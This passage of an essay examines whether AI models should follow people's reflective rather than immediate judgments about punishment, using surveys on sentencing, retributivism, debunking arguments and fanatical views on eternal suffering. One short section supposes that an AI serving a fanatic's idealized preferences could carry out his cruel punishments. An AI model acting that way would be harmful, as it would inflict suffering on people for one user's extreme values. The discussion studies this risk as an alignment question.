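In *The Disutility of Injustice*, Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010) asked 317 American adults to rank 24 short cases by how blameworthy the person was, and then to choose a punishment for each. Twelve cases ranged from an innocent mistake to murder. The other twelve came from real prosecutions under tough crime-control rules, such as "three strikes" laws, which impose very long sentences on repeat offenders. The table shows some of the results. The right-hand column gives the average time served in state prisons for that type of crime for the first three cases, and the court's sentence for the others.

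| Case | Participants' average sentence | Actual punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Clubbing someone during a robbery | 12.0 years | 4.3 years |
| Assault after a soccer game, causing a wound that needed stitches | 5.0 years | 2.6 years |
| Stealing a microwave from a house | 2.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Petty fraud over an air conditioner, under a three-strikes law | 3.1 years | Life |
| Cocaine in the trunk of a car | 4.2 years | Life without parole |
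| Sex with an underage girl whom the man reasonably believed to be older | 2.9 years | 40 to 60 years |

For ordinary crimes, participants were often two or three times as severe as the courts, although the state averages cover a wide range of cases. For cases prosecuted under the crime-control rules, participants were far milder than the courts. Robinson and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the rules and do not claim they are typical.

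They also describe an Ohio survey in which 88 percent of people supported a three-strikes law. When the same people read about an offender with two earlier crimes who had committed another serious one, only 17 percent gave him life in prison.

Empirical desert therefore gives little support to slogans about toughness. It favours the eighteen months that Ruth gives a burglar whose case is described to her over her complaint about the courts. But it gives no extra weight to what she would think after a weekend of discussion. If 300 people gave up an intuition that the rest of the country still held, a law based on their new view might lose credibility with everyone else.

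*Putting Desert in Its Place* (Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, 2013) reports seven studies that cast doubt on much of the theory. People agreed fairly well on which traditional crimes are worse, but poorly on how much punishment each deserves. They were not reliably more willing to obey the law when it matched their views. Except for the most serious crimes, they were also willing to depart from desert if they believed something else would prevent crime.

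Robinson's own data show similar disagreement about amounts. In a pilot test, 46 University of Pennsylvania students gave the microwave thief an average of 8.4 months, less than a third of what the national sample gave him. A model could learn from such answers that robbery is worse than burglary, but they would not give it an agreed sentence for either crime.

Even if Robinson is right about credibility, his argument shows only that following shared intuitions is useful. A majority could share an unjust intuition about a minority, and a law that followed it would be credible to most people and still unjust.

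### When reflection supports retribution

Rawls's method can also lead to severe conclusions. The legal philosopher Michael Moore uses a version of it to defend retributivism, the view that culpable wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that this is reason enough to punish them. *Does suffering suffice?* (Bauer and Poama, 2020) describes how he asks readers to imagine committing a terrible crime, such as killing a girlfriend because she slipped out of their embrace while asleep. He expects them to feel so guilty that no suffering would seem more than they deserved. He infers from several such cases the general principle that guilty people must suffer. Someone who followed these steps calmly and agreed with each would have a considered judgment in favour of severity.

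Bauer and Poama tested whether ordinary people share this view. About 900 people judged a rape case described to them, then said what punishment should be for, first in their own words and then by ranking five aims. The results seem to contradict Moore's claim that retributive judgments are widespread, and are mixed on whether suffering alone is enough for justice. But Moore's claim is about what people believe on reflection, and participants took an average of 5.3 minutes to complete the survey, which is hardly enough time to test that.

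Some philosophers instead question where retributive intuitions come from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this kind of argument with an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values similarly lack justification, because they were shaped by natural selection, which does not track moral truth.

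Dale and Saad cite a 2017 paper by the philosopher Isaac Wiegman that applies a debunking argument to retribution. The urge to hit back might have spread because it discouraged others from cheating our ancestors, whether or not cheats deserved to suffer. Robinson and Darley think that intuitions of justice are so widely shared that their source must be insulated from much of human experience. Such wide agreement is convenient for lawmakers, but a debunker would be more suspicious of intuitions whose source is insulated in this way.

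Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial. A common objection is that they prove too much. Natural selection presumably shaped compassion too, so the same reasoning could undermine Ruth's sympathy for a young man with a clean record. Also, showing that an intuition is unjustified doesn't show that its opposite is true. Dale and Saad think the arguments still matter because they can affect how confident we should be in different moral views. That is a reason to hold retributive convictions less firmly, but not nearly enough reason to ignore them.

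### Would reflection soften everyone?

A few people seem to want punishments far beyond anything a court would impose. Althaus and colleagues, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the 1,084 who passed checks on attention, honesty and consistency. They counted how many of these people met all of the following conditions:

- They agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
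- They chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain.
- They said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

Between 11 and 14 percent did so in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

Less careful measures gave much higher figures. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed with creating hell, 25 percent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 percent met all the conditions. Only 13 percent of the original Pakistani sample had passed the checks. In the unfiltered data from China, a quarter of respondents appeared to think that at least 58 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Among those who passed the checks, a quarter appeared to think that at least 10 percent did.

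Random clicking cannot explain the main result. Three of the seven points on the first scale counted as agreement, "Forever" was one of eleven options, and almost any position on the last slider qualified, so someone answering at random would meet all the conditions about 4 percent of the time (3/7 × 1/11). But Althaus and colleagues suspect that some respondents read quickly and merely expressed how much they dislike evil people. Anyone who picked the harshest answer each time would have counted as consistent. The samples were also unrepresentative, and translation may have changed what the questions meant.

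These answers are also raw opinions. Nobody gave respondents arguments against eternal punishment or asked them to think about what "forever" involves, so the survey cannot show how many would stand by their answers.

Althaus and colleagues also argue that reflection might not change fanatics, and this argument does not depend on the percentages. They define a fanatic as someone who is certain of being right, divides people into good and evil, and accepts any means, including violence. Such a person may deny that learning more should change anyone's beliefs, because he thinks he already has the truth from a holy book or a leader. If he became more like the person he wishes he were, he might become more zealous. An AI that served his idealized preferences could then carry out his punishments.

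Yudkowsky considered a similar case in his original proposal, suggesting that terrorists skilled enough to build such an AI might also have the humility to base it on deeper principles and include everyone's wishes. Althaus and colleagues reply that the terrorists could steal the technology without acquiring the humility. The researchers think there might be a better procedure, one that made people learn in a neutral way. Some fanatics might even accept it, confident that the truth would prove them right.

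Nobody has tested any of this on actual fanatics. The argument works best against theories that let each person define their own ideal self. Excluding malice, as Harsanyi does, would block some of the worst results, but it requires building a moral judgment into the process from the start.

### Choosing between ideal selves

Ordinary people also have more than one possible ideal self. If one version of Ruth spent a year with burglary victims and another spent a year with prisoners' families, both would know more than she does now, and they might disagree about the eighteen months.

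In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. He finds the view circular, because you already need some values to decide which changes would improve you. It is also indeterminate, because different improvements may give different answers. And it can encourage passivity, because waiting to discover what your ideal self thinks can be a way of avoiding a decision. Carlsmith doubts that idealization provides a privileged standard of value. He says that people can still make mistakes by the standards they already hold, and that they can choose how much authority to give to different kinds of reflection.

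If ranking considered judgments above first reactions is partly a choice, developers could ask people to make it. A survey of about 1,000 American online workers suggests that many would accept the results of reflection without expecting to change their own minds. More than four in five thought they were unlikely to change their moral beliefs in the next ten years. Most of those who considered early abortion acceptable said they would still consider it acceptable if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious.

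Yet on average the same people agreed that good policy could come from democracy, long thought or a debate between well-meaning experts. They also imagined a future society of wiser, better-informed people whose conclusions contradicted their own view of abortion. Even then, they leaned towards accepting the results of six of the seven methods on offer. (The exception was asking friends and family.)

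Their tolerance may be partly optimism, because most expected each method to produce results closer to their own views. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys, and the sample was not nationally representative. None of the moral questions concerned punishment, so we don't know whether people would defer in the same way about punishing criminals. A developer could find out by asking Ruth, before she deliberates, whether a model should follow her later view even if it is harsher than her present one, and by asking her neighbour the same question about a milder view.
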